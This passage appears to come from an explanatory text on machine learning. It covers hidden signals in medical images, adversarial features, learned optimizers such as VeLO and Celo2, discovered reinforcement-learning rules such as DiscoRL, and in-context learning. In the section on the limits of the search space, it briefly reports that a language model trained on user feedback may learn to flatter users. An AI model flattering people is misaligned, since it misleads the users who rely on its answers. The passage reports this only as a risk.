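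Predictions of sex are also less accurate for photographs from a new site or of diseased eyes. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, found that accuracy fell from 86.5% on data like the training set to 78.6% at another site, and to 69.4% for eyes at that site with disease in the fovea, the centre of sharp vision. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, reported an AUC of 0.80 in a mixed population of eye patients.

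### Race from an X-ray

Radiologists generally assume that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray, and that race therefore plays no part in reading one. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They used three collections of chest X-rays, each with more than 220,000 images, and also CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of hands and necks. The networks worked almost as well on chest X-rays from other hospitals as on those from the hospitals that supplied their training data.

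To find out how, the researchers then tested whether other facts about a patient could predict race without the image, and whether damaging the image would remove the signal.

| What the model had to work with | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, same collection as in training | 0.94–0.99 |
| Chest X-ray, a different collection | 0.96–0.98 |
| Body-mass index only | 0.52–0.55 |
| Recorded diseases only | 0.57–0.61 |
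| Age, sex, disease and build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-ray with bone-density information removed | 0.94–0.96 |
| Chest X-ray with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred chest X-ray | 0.64–0.72 |

(The chest X-ray figures in the first two rows are for recognising Black patients.)

The signal was also spread across the image. In most cases, the networks could predict race almost as well from a ninth of the image as from the whole. They even did well on images filtered to leave only fine texture, which the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate any feature responsible, and concluded that removing racial information from medical images might be impossible.

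They also argued that the networks were not relying on differences in how hospitals take X-rays. Predictions remained accurate when they used data from a single hospital or a single type of equipment, and in two of the collections all patients went through the same process, "presumably independently of race". Later work gives some reason to doubt this. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that technical settings contribute a lot to race detection, particularly the view position (how the patient faces the machine). This can vary within one hospital, for example because some patients are too ill to stand. *RadDiff* (2026), which compares sets of X-rays and describes the differences in words, goes further and attributes race prediction largely to non-biological causes.

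These findings don't fully explain the earlier results, and it remains unclear how much of the signal comes from the body. This matters because a hospital that standardised how it takes X-rays still wouldn't remove any signal that comes from its patients' bodies.

A network that can detect a patient's race may not use it when diagnosing disease. Gichoya and colleagues say that diagnostic models "appear to make use of this capability", based on earlier studies in which models performed worse for some racial groups, but their own experiments did not test this. A model can perform worse for one group without using race, for instance because of how the hospital took the images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* notes that the internal features of single-disease models contained about as much racial information as those of a network trained on everyday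 photographs. This suggests that the diagnostic models had learned to rely on race only slightly, if at all.

### Patterns too faint to see

Someone may still locate and explain the signal in a retinal image or an X-ray. But in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) studied features that people cannot see even when looking directly at them.

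Researchers already knew that a tiny change to an image, invisible to a person, could make a network mistake a dog for a cat. Many regarded this as a fault in the network. Ilyas and colleagues suspected that these changes add real features of cats, which the network had learned because they help it classify ordinary photographs. They tested this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories:

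1. They trained a network on the ordinary pictures.
2. They took each training picture, chose a new category at random, and made a tiny change so that the network put the picture in that category. A dog might now count as a cat, though it still looked like a dog.
3. They relabelled each picture with its new category. To a person, the labels were now nonsense.
4. They trained a new network on only these pictures, then tested it on ordinary, unaltered ones with the correct labels.

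If the tiny changes had been meaningless, the new network should have scored about 10%, the same as guessing. It scored 63.3%. In a harsher version, every dog got the same wrong label, every cat got another, and so on. The network still scored 43.7%, even though the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Ordinary training gave about 95%.

One objection to the first figure is that the researchers may have added faint traces of visible features when they altered a picture. Gabriel Goh estimated in a 2019 response that these traces alone could give an accuracy of about 24% in the random version, but only about 7%, which is worse than guessing, in the harsher one. The harsher version is therefore better evidence, despite its lower score.

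Nobody has listed these features in words. The researchers built some training sets that contained mostly these features and others that contained mostly features that survive small changes. This separated the two groups but didn't identify any single feature. The experiment also doesn't show whether the features come from the objects or from the way people collected and compressed the photographs, because the test pictures came from the same collection and features from either source would have worked on them.

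### Telling a discovery from an artefact

A strange feature can reflect something new about the world or just how people gathered the data. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes models for detecting COVID-19 that had learned to recognise which institution an X-ray came from, and models for pneumonia that had learned to do much the same. When one hospital has more sick patients than another, a model can use this feature to predict illness well without detecting anything about a patient's lungs.

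Models can also learn the patterns of the people who label their data. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) examined a model that describes skin conditions. Among images of the same disease, the odds that annotators had recorded redness were 0.17 times as high on dark skin as on light skin, perhaps because redness is harder to see on dark skin. The model, which never received the patient's skin type, reproduced most of the gap on new images, with a ratio of 0.25. An automatic check for labelling errors flagged the redness labels somewhat more often on dark skin, but the difference was not statistically significant in any of three runs.

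Testing a model on data from somewhere else would catch a model that recognises hospitals, but not necessarily the skin model. If annotators everywhere overlook redness on dark skin, the new labels will contain the same mistake and the model will appear to be right. The same goes for X-rays if hospitals in general tend to use different positions for different groups of patients.

A researcher who suspects a particular artefact can test it more directly. They can measure how well it predicts the answer without the image, as Gichoya and colleagues did with body-mass index, or compare only cases in which it is the same, such as X-rays taken from one position. Both methods require somebody to have thought of the right artefact and recorded it.

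It also helps to find a case where two explanations predict different results. The 36 photographs of women with Turner syndrome were enough to reject an idea that thousands of ordinary photographs could not have settled. Without such a case, researchers can try to turn the feature into something they can measure and check it on new data, as Delavari and colleagues did. By that standard, several of the retinal markers are real differences between the men and women in those photographs, whatever else the networks use. The X-ray signal has not yet passed the same test.

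The most direct test is to change the suspected feature and leave everything else alone. The lender with the scanned forms can do this easily, by scoring the same applicants with the scanned-form entry switched on and then off to see whether the predicted risk changes. Features in a photograph are harder to change separately, but a generative model can sometimes do it. According to *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)*, Lang and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on medical images and then an image generator that showed which visible attributes affected the classifier's output. They treated these attributes as a source of hypotheses, because the method can show what a classifier responds to but not what causes the pattern in people. For example, if adding darker eyelashes to a photograph of an eye made a classifier more likely to label it "female", the researchers would have identified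 a feature it uses, but they would still need to find out whether the pattern came from mascara.

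## Learning rules that are themselves learned

The small network in the previous section formed a feature that nobody had specified, but it did so by gradient descent, a rule that people had written. Training can also produce the rule itself. A *learned optimizer* is a trained neural network used as an update rule in place of a hand-written formula. In the systems described here, somebody wrote a separate program, the outer loop, to train the rule. Learning procedures can also form inside a trained model without such a program.

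### One optimization inside another

As with the lender in thirty countries, the inner loop trains each learner with a rule that has its own adjustable numbers, φ. If each learner takes N steps, the outer loop searches for the φ that leaves learners with the lowest loss at the end, averaged over tasks:

best φ = the φ that minimises the average, over tasks, of the loss after N steps

φ affects this average only through the N steps of training. To find out how good a particular φ is, the outer loop generally has to train learners with it.

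A case with one weight and one step can be solved by hand. Suppose there are two tasks, each with loss ½ax², where x is the weight and a is 1 in the first task and 3 in the second. Both losses are lowest at x = 0, but the second rises more steeply. The learner starts at x = 1 and takes one step of gradient descent. The rule's only adjustable number is the step size η.

1. The slope of ½ax² is ax, which equals a at the start. One step therefore takes x from 1 to 1 − ηa.
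2. The loss after the step is ½a(1 − ηa)².
3. The average over the two tasks is ½ × [½(1 − η)² + 3/2 × (1 − 3η)²], which simplifies to 1 − 5η + 7η².
4. The slope of this average is −5 + 14η, which is zero at η = 5/14, or about 0.357.

| Step size | Loss in the gentle bowl (a = 1) | Loss in the steep bowl (a = 3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.222 | 0 | 0.111 |
| 5/14 | 0.207 | 0.008 | 0.107 |
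| 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

Somebody chose the two bowls, the starting point and the single step, and decided to average the results. The step size of 5/14 followed from those choices without anyone picking it directly. It is not the best step size for either bowl alone, but it is close to the steep bowl's best value of 1/3 because overshooting raises the loss much more there.

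The result depends on the mix of tasks. If nine tasks in ten were gentle, the best shared step size would be 1/2. The rule can also fail on a task unlike the ones that produced it. In a bowl with a = 6, a step size of 5/14 moves x from 1 to about −1.14, and the loss rises from 3 to 3.9. Anyone can work out that this rule increases the loss when a exceeds 5.6, but nobody can do the same calculation for a rule with thousands of parameters.

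### Training the outer loop

Real rules are too complicated to solve this way, so the outer loop improves φ a little at a time. Researchers mostly use one of two methods to find which changes to φ would lower the final loss.

A *meta-gradient* comes from applying the chain rule backwards through the inner loop. Suppose η is 0.1. In the steep bowl, the step takes x to 0.7, where the slope of the loss is 2.1. A small increase in η would lower x by three times that amount, so the loss changes at a rate of 2.1 × −3 = −6.3. The same calculation gives −0.9 in the gentle bowl, and the average is −3.6, so η should go up. A person still has to choose the outer loop's step size. If it is 0.05, η moves to 0.28, then 0.334, then 0.350, and settles at 5/14.

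The method takes a lot of memory and computation when the inner loop is long. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, explain that it requires gradients of gradients, and that a simple implementation has to store the learner's weights and intermediate signals for every inner step. Researchers often limit the calculation to a short window of steps, so the outer loop can miss later effects. Kemaev and colleagues rearranged the calculation, which cut memory use more than tenfold in some set-ups and running time by up to 25%.

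Meta-gradients can also become very large. In the bowl example, each extra inner step multiplies the effect of an earlier change by 1 − ηa. With η = 1 and a = 3, that factor is −2, so 20 steps multiply the effect by more than a million.

*Evolution strategies* avoid the chain rule altogether. The program nudges φ by a random amount in one direction and then by the same amount in the other, trains learners with both versions, and compares the results. In the bowls, a nudge of 0.05 from η = 0.1 gives average losses of 0.4075 at 0.15 and 0.7675 at 0.05. The difference is −0.36 over a gap of 0.1, which again makes −3.6. For a rule with many parameters, the program nudges them all at once and averages over many random nudges:

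estimated slope = average of ε × [M(φ + ε) − M(φ − ε)] / 2σ²

Here ε is the nudge, σ is its typical size, and M is the loss that the outer loop is meant to lower. The program doesn't have to store the inner steps, and averaging over nearby values of φ smooths out the extreme slopes. But the method needs a great many training runs, because each pair of runs gives only noisy information about any one parameter. Persistent evolution strategies, a variant that needs less computation, updates φ partway through each run instead of waiting for the end.

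It isn't obvious which method to use for a given problem. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several methods for reinforcement learning because hardly anyone had done so before.

### Learned optimizers from 2016 to 2022

Modern work on learned optimizers began in 2016, when Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues represented the update rule as an LSTM, a network that keeps a memory of earlier inputs. They applied the same LSTM to every weight separately, so the rule could train a network of any size. They used meta-gradients for the outer loop. Other researchers later tried hierarchies of such networks, and also much smaller networks without memory.

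These rules had to compete with Adam, a hand-designed update rule that became the usual choice for neural networks. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, and uses both to set the step size. The user still has to choose a learning rate and often a schedule for changing it.

At Google, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, tried to replace all of this with a single rule that needed no tuning. It works in two stages:

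1. For each block of weights in the model, such as one layer's matrix, an LSTM reads summary information: the average and spread of the weights, recent gradients, the training loss, and how much of the training run has passed.
2. The LSTM outputs the weights of a tiny network with four units in each hidden layer. This network reads information about a single weight and its gradients, and outputs the change to that weight.

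The team generated training tasks by sampling a type of model, a dataset and a loss function. Some tasks involved training other learned optimizers. The outer loop used evolution strategies, with batches of 10,000 to 40,000 tasks, and trained every model to completion for each gradient estimate. The process took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's chip for machine learning).

On a benchmark of 83 fairly small tasks, VeLO trained every model faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate. It was more than four times as fast on about half of them. It also usually beat a relative of Adam, even after the team had tried 1,000 settings for that optimizer on each task.

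Like experts tuning by hand, VeLO increases its step sizes early in training and decreases them towards the end, although nobody programmed this schedule. More strangely, its step sizes for different blocks of weights can differ by a factor of a million, and the loss sometimes stalls or even rises for part of a run before dropping sharply at the end. The choice of objective probably explains this pattern in the loss. Earlier researchers had mostly scored the average loss over a whole run, but Metz and colleagues scored only the final loss, so the outer loop did not penalise high loss in the middle. They describe learned optimizers as often even more inscrutable than hand-designed ones, so researchers have to reverse-engineer them.

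VeLO did worse on tasks unlike those in its training. It fell behind ordinary optimizers on models with more than about 500 million weights, and on runs longer than about 200,000 steps. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned hand-designed rule that used a quarter as much data per step. In one reinforcement-learning test, a simulated four-legged robot trained by VeLO learned only to stand still. These failures resemble the one on the bowl with a = 6, but nobody could have calculated these limits beforehand.

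An independent test was less favourable even on moderately sized models. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers at their default settings on four standard workloads. VeLO had the lowest training loss on one of them, which used graphs of molecules. When training an image classifier, its final training loss was 0.105, compared with 0.047 for Adam, although it did better than Adam on images outside the training set.

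Rezk and colleagues also disputed the claim that VeLO needs no tuning, because the user has to specify the length of the run in advance. On one workload, VeLO reached the target training loss in time only when they specified a length 25% below the full budget, while on another it did so only when they specified the full budget.

### Learned optimizers in 2025 and 2026

Training an optimizer now takes far less compute. *Celo* (2025) describes a learned optimizer that needed only 24 GPU-hours of outer training and outperformed 15 hand-designed optimizers, as well as VeLO, on a varied set of unfamiliar tasks. But it failed on large models. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) attribute this to Celo having learned its schedule of step sizes along with everything else.

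Celo2 leaves the step size to the user and learns only the direction of each update. It also borrows a technique from Muon, a newer hand-designed optimizer. Adam treats a layer's weights as separate numbers, whereas Muon treats them as a matrix and evens out each update so that a few directions don't dominate it. The outer loop for Celo2 took 4.5 GPU-hours and used four tasks, all of them classifying 8 × 8 pixel images. The learned rule stayed stable on a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than anything in its training, and beat tuned versions of VeLO and AdamW, a variant of Adam.

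Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, improved the outer loop instead. They noticed that restarting every inner run from scratch devotes most of the effort to early steps, which the rule soon handles well. Their method, ELO, often resumes a run from the point where progress stopped. It also first trains the learned optimizer to imitate a hand-designed one, then gradually switches to rewarding low loss.

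| Learned optimizer | Outer training | Compared with hand-designed optimizers |
|---|---|---|
| VeLO (2022) | 4,000 TPU-months | Faster than tuned Adam on small tasks, behind on models above about 500 million weights |
| Celo (2025) | 24 GPU-hours | Ahead of 15 optimizers on unfamiliar tasks, but poor on large models |
| Celo2 (2026) | 4.5 GPU-hours | Ahead of AdamW up to 1.3 billion weights, about level with Muon at 124 million |
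| Celo2 with ELO (2026) | Under 7 GPU-hours | Ahead of Muon at 30 and 124 million weights, behind it at 1.3 billion |

The better of two Celo2 variants barely beat Muon, finishing with a loss of 3.3559 against Muon's 3.3564, while the default Celo2 finished slightly behind at 3.3679. Celo2 also needs more memory than Adam, so a company has little reason to switch for such a small gain.

Some comparisons are less demanding. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) tests its learned optimizer against Adam and plain gradient descent at their default settings. This shows how the learned optimizer performs without tuning, but not how it would compare with tuned versions of the other two.

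The companies that train the largest models still use hand-designed rules, as far as they disclose their methods. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls AdamW the standard for language models and cites evidence that Muon trains multi-billion-parameter models with about half the computation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose developers adopted Muon.

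Learned optimizers have caught up partly because people again design some of their parts. VeLO learned its own schedule and step sizes. Celo2 leaves those to the user and applies a formula from Muon to the network's output, and ELO starts from an imitation of AdamW or Muon. This makes the rules more dependable, but it also means their success is only partly due to learning.

### Learning what to predict

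A learned optimizer usually receives gradients of a loss that a person designed. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, designing that loss is a large part of the problem. A reward measures how well the agent did, but it doesn't identify which earlier actions were responsible.

The usual solution is for the agent to predict its future reward, called the *value* of its situation. Suppose an agent walks down a corridor and receives a reward of 1 at the end, and the designer discounts future rewards by 10% per step. The agent adjusts each prediction towards the reward it just received plus 0.9 times its prediction for the next position. After enough walks, it predicts 1 just before the end, 0.9 a step earlier and 0.81 a step before that. Using one prediction to correct another is called *bootstrapping*. People invented both the idea of value and the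 formula for updating the predictions.

In 2020, Oh, Hessel and colleagues, in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tried to let the outer loop discover both what to predict and how to use it. They called the result Learned Policy Gradient, or LPG. The agent outputs its *policy*, which is the probability of each action, and also 30 numbers, y, with no preset meaning. The rule is an LSTM that reads a stretch of experience backwards and produces two things for each step: a number p̂ that says how much more or less likely the chosen action should become, and a target ŷ for the 30 predictions. The agent then changes its weights in the direction

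p̂ × (gradient of the log-probability of the action) − α × (gradient of the distance between y and ŷ)

where α sets how much the predictions count. The outer loop uses meta-gradients to find the rule that gives agents the highest total reward at the end of their training.

The rule receives the rewards, the probability of the chosen action and the agent's predictions, but not the picture on the screen or the name of the action. This restriction lets the same rule work in games with completely different controls. It also makes the rule hard to discover, because the 30 predictions have no effect on behaviour at first and become useful only if the rule both gives them a meaning and uses it. Training was very unstable until the researchers added several terms to keep the updates moderate.

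The 15 training environments were toy worlds, made up of small grids with objects to collect and chains of states in which the first action determines a reward that arrives much later. LPG did better than A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm, in most of them. A version limited to ordinary value predictions did much worse than LPG, so learning what to predict was important.

Oh and colleagues checked what the 30 numbers contained by training a small network to recover the true value of each position from the predictions alone. On new grids, the network was almost as accurate as a hand-designed method at the original discount rate. It could also recover values for agents that discount the future more heavily, which was not possible from a single value prediction. So LPG had roughly rediscovered the value function, with some extra information. Unlike the hand-designed method, LPG has no proof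 that its predictions will converge in simple worlds, although in tests they reached almost the same result from two random starting points.

LPG also transferred to Atari video games, although its training included nothing like them. Its agents exceeded human scores on 14 games, but overall it performed worse than the better hand-designed algorithms. Adding more toy worlds to the outer loop, especially the chains with delayed rewards, improved its Atari results.

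### DiscoRL

Five years later, a Google DeepMind team that included several of the same researchers tried a similar approach on a much larger scale. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) trained LPG's successor, DiscoRL, directly on complex games. As in LPG, agents output a policy and some additional predictions with no preset meaning. A neural network called the *meta-network* replaces the hand-written loss function. Discovery works like this:

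1. The meta-network starts with random weights, so it begins as a random update rule.
2. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, acts and collects experience.
3. The meta-network reads each agent's rewards and predictions and produces targets for its policy and predictions. The loss is the distance from these targets, and each agent changes its weights to reduce it.
4. The outer loop estimates how well the agents now perform and calculates the meta-gradient, which shows how to change the meta-network so that they would do better.
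5. All the agents share the improved meta-network, and the cycle repeats.

Afterwards, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch. Discovery for the final version used 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, and the team used the memory-saving method of Kemaev and colleagues to make the meta-gradients practical to compute.

The team tested whether the rule worked in environments that had played no part in its discovery.

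| Rule | Environments used for discovery | Unseen environments in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
| Disco103 | The Atari games, ProcGen and DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |

These benchmarks are quite different. ProcGen generates new levels for simple games, DMLab-30 consists of tasks in three-dimensional worlds, Crafter is a survival game, NetHack is a text-based dungeon game, and Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing algorithms on several challenging benchmarks. The rule improved when they added more environments, more varied ones, and more experience. It also worked for agents much larger than those used in its training, which is where VeLO had struggled.

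They also examined the predictions that had no preset meaning, and found that these track important events a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards and the future *entropy* of the policy, which measures how evenly the agent will spread its probability over the available actions. The second is more surprising because it concerns the agent's own behavior rather than the game, and an ordinary value prediction would not contain it. But knowing what the predictions track does not explain how the meta-network uses them to set its targets.

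Anyone can inspect Disco103, because Google DeepMind's *DiscoRL* (2025) contains the rule's weights and code for training agents with it or discovering new rules. The developer Asystemoffields, in *disco-103*, converted the weights to another software library and counted 754,778 of them. The surrounding code is readable, but the learning method is encoded in those numbers and not in a one-line formula like the value formula for the corridor.

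### Tests by other researchers

Because the weights are public, other people can check how far the rule transfers. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) compared Disco103 with DQN, a hand-designed algorithm from 2015, using small agents and short training runs. Gaspard also tried to discover a new rule on games that nobody designed, where randomly chosen neural networks determined how the games worked and what they rewarded. The table gives average scores over five agents, and higher is better.

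| Game | Untrained rule | Rule from random games | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 beat DQN on only two of the six games. Gaspard's agents read the console's memory instead of the screen and trained for 4 million steps, whereas the original Atari tests used 200 million. With conditions this different, the result doesn't contradict the original ones, but it does suggest that the rule's advantage depends on the kind of agent and the amount of training.

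The rule trained on random games did better than the untrained one everywhere, so a rule can learn something useful from machine-made tasks. The tasks still involved some human design, because Gaspard wrote the procedure for generating the games and kept only those on which an algorithm related to DQN could beat simple patterns of actions.

Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103 with a teammate that was learning at the same time, a situation its discovery never included. In one navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.07 over a short run. But when they paired the trained agent with its original, untrained partner, it scored 0.12 lower than before training. The team's improvement came from the partner and from how the two had adapted to each other.

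In a cooperative cooking game, agents trained by Disco103 averaged 10.0 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 3.0 for agents trained by a hand-designed rule, which had averaged 18.5 with their usual partner. Luo and Li also found fewer collisions between the Disco103 agents and their new partners. Both results would have been hard to predict from Disco103's record on single-player games.

Designers can still guarantee some properties of a learned rule by building them in. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) describes a rule for repeated two-player games. The rule should not depend on what the two actions are called, so the program runs it twice, once with the labels swapped, and averages the results. This guarantees that the names don't matter, whatever the outer loop has learned.

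### Limits of the search space

Joel Lehman, a machine-learning researcher who reviewed DiscoRL for *Nature* when it came out, thought the work impressive but did not agree that it had achieved AI that improves itself without people, and noted that its authors had not claimed so either. He argued that the main conceptual advance came from people, who devised a new way for the meta-network to represent a learning algorithm. This representation defined a space of possible rules that was broad enough to include new algorithms, yet narrow and smooth enough to search. Truly different conceptions of reinforcement learning fall outside that space, and only new human insights could bring them in.

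The two bowls show why. A rule that divided the slope by the steepness a would reach zero loss in one step in both bowls. No value of η can do this, however long the outer loop runs, because the formula doesn't divide by a, and somebody would have to add that division.

The space can still contain ideas that nobody deliberately put there. LPG learned to predict value even though its designers never told it to. But they had given it a set of predictions, a way of moving them towards targets, and access to the prediction for the next state, which are more or less the parts a value function needs. This fits Lehman's view fairly well, because the outer loop found a good way to assemble the parts but did not supply them.

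Lehman also doubted that meta-gradients could produce endless innovation, since they make one small improvement after another instead of exploring very different ideas. Lehman thought language models that write code were a more promising way to explore, and saw evolutionary methods as another possibility.

People also choose what the outer loop rewards, and Lehman pointed out that nobody knows how to write reliable rewards for complex real-world tasks. For example, a language model trained on users' feedback may learn to flatter them. A better update rule would not fix that, and might only make the model learn it sooner.

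## Learning procedures that form inside trained models

Ordinary training can produce a network that learns during a task, even without an outer loop built for that purpose, because such learning is a good way to score well on many different tasks. The network's weights stay fixed during the task, so anything it learns about the task exists only in its internal signals and is lost when the program resets them.

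### Agents that keep learning with frozen weights

A *two-armed bandit* is a game with two slot machines, each with its own unknown probability of paying out. A player with 100 pulls has to try both machines often enough to tell which is better, without wasting too many pulls on the worse one. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained an LSTM with 48 units on 20,000 of these games, with new probabilities in each. Before every pull, the network received its last choice, the resulting reward and the number of the pull.

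They then froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new games, and it still worked out which machine was better. It lost less reward to bad pulls than two well-known hand-designed strategies, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this problem. These results come from the best five of 100 training settings, so a typical run may do worse. Without the reward among its inputs, the network did no better than chance.

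The learned strategy depended on the games used in training. In some games, the two machines' win probabilities always added up to 1, so a win on one machine was evidence that the other had a lower win probability. Networks trained on those games played them better than networks trained on independent machines, but played worse when the machines were independent.

In another game, nine machines always paid 1 and one paid 5. An eleventh paid 1 or less, and the exact amount indicated which machine paid 5. With five pulls, the network learned to use the eleventh machine first and then the best machine four times, which earns 20.55 on average. Trying the ordinary machines one by one until finding the best would have averaged 11.

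At about the same time, Duan, Schulman and colleagues trained a similar agent on games with more machines (*RL²*, 2016). The table gives the average total reward.

| Game | Random choice | UCB | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 machines, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 machines, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 machines, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

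RL² fell behind on the largest game. But when Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, it performed as well as the index. The network could therefore carry out a better procedure than the one reinforcement learning had found.

Both teams wanted the network to learn, so they fed the rewards back into it and preserved its memory throughout each task. They left only the learning procedure unspecified.

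### Learning from examples in a prompt

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of ordinary text, but the model can also pick up a task from its input without any change to its weights. This is called *in-context learning*. For example, if someone gives the model ten film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by an unlabelled one, it will usually label the last review correctly.

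Most language models are *transformers*, networks in which *attention* layers let each position in a sequence use information from other positions. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that a single simplified attention layer can do the same calculation as a step of gradient descent.

Suppose a prompt gives two examples: an input of 1 has an output of 2, and an input of 2 has an output of 4. The task is to predict the output for an input of 3. Gradient descent would fit the formula output = w × input. If w starts at 0 and the objective is half the average squared error, the objective's slope at that point is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4)/2 = −5. One step with a step size of 0.3 moves w to 1.5, and the prediction is 1.5 × 3 = 4.5.

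An attention layer can get there without ever computing w:

1. It multiplies the new input by each example's input, which gives 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6.
2. It multiplies these by the examples' outputs and adds the results: 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30.
3. It multiplies the total by 0.3/2, which gives 4.5.

The two methods always give the same result because they multiply and add the same numbers in a different order. The layer can also replace each example's output with the error that remains, here 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and 4 − 3 = 1. A second identical layer then performs another step and raises the prediction to 5.625, closer to the correct answer of 6.

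This shows only that suitable weights exist. To see whether training would find them, Von Oswald and colleagues trained a layer on random problems of this type, with ten inputs per example. On 10,000 new problems, its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step, and its weights matched the hand-built ones after rescaling. It also failed in the same way as the gradient step when the inputs were larger than in training, much as the step size of 5/14 failed in a steeper bowl. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and behaved like an improved version of it.

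The match also has a theoretical explanation. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of this kind can do no better than one gradient step. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a related proof in which the best step is *preconditioned*, meaning it rescales some directions more than others. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a rescaling suited to the usual training examples can make learning much faster on typical prompts. Training tunes this general procedure to the problems in the training data.

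### Do large language models work this way?

These experiments used small transformers trained specifically on regression problems. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argued that the experiments provide little evidence about models trained on ordinary text. For a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the hand-built solution would need more than 99.99% of the numbers in some weight matrices to be zero, and the real matrices have far fewer zeros.

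A gradient step on a batch gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, but LLaMA's predictions changed when Shen and colleagues reordered the examples in its prompt. Reordering affected the predictions more than it did under versions of gradient descent that take examples one at a time. The researchers also fine-tuned the model on the examples from its prompts, which changed its predictions differently from having them in the prompt.

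This is good evidence against the simple claim that in-context learning is the same as fine-tuning the model. It is weaker evidence against the claim that in-context learning is gradient descent on a small model inside the large one, because the researchers could test only a few likely locations for such a model. They concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remained an open hypothesis.

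Dherin, Munn and colleagues later proved, in *Learning without training* (2025), that a prompt has exactly the same effect on part of a transformer as a small change in its weights. For example, suppose a weight of 2 multiplies a signal, and the prompt raises that signal from 3 to 4.5. The product is 9, which a weight of 3 would have given without the prompt. But this works for any prompt, and even for an untrained network, so the proof supports the equivalence less than it seems to and can't show that a model is learning anything useful. Dherin and colleagues make clear that the model never computes the new weights. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, found a similar correspondence between reading scored examples and a standard reinforcement-learning method, but it is exact only under simplifying conditions.

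Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, compared the behaviour of three language models with that of two simple classifiers given the same labelled texts. The models agreed slightly more often with a nearest-neighbour classifier than with logistic regression, which learns by gradient descent. The nearest-neighbour method here amounts to a majority vote among the examples in the prompt, so the agreement doesn't reveal much about the models' mechanism. The models also used information that wasn't in the examples. With ten examples of film-review sentiment, GPT-4o-mini was right 92% of the time, compared with 72% and 73% for the classifiers.

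Part of the disagreement may come from treating in-context learning as a single procedure. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences of ten symbols, using tables of probabilities that set how likely each symbol was to follow another. A network can predict the next symbol by memorising the tables used in training and identifying which one produced the current sequence. It can also count which symbols have followed the current one earlier in the sequence, which works even for tables not used in training.

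Networks trained on few tables memorised them and failed on new ones, while networks trained on many learned to count. Networks trained on an intermediate number first learned to count and later switched to memorising. Gibson and colleagues cut connections one at a time, replacing the signal on each with its average, and found that the two strategies used different circuits. In the counting circuit, one attention layer records which symbol came before each position. The next layer finds earlier appearances of the current symbol and reads off the symbols that followed them.

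Large models may also both retrieve familiar tasks and learn new ones. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) distinguishes these two modes and reports similar internal patterns in 12 pretrained models. But the theory remains unsettled even for simple regression. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites evidence that transformers trained on regression fail when the kind of prompt changes, which suggests memorisation. This failure is evidence against the models using an exact least-squares solution, but not necessarily against gradient descent, which can also fail on unfamiliar inputs when its step size is fixed.

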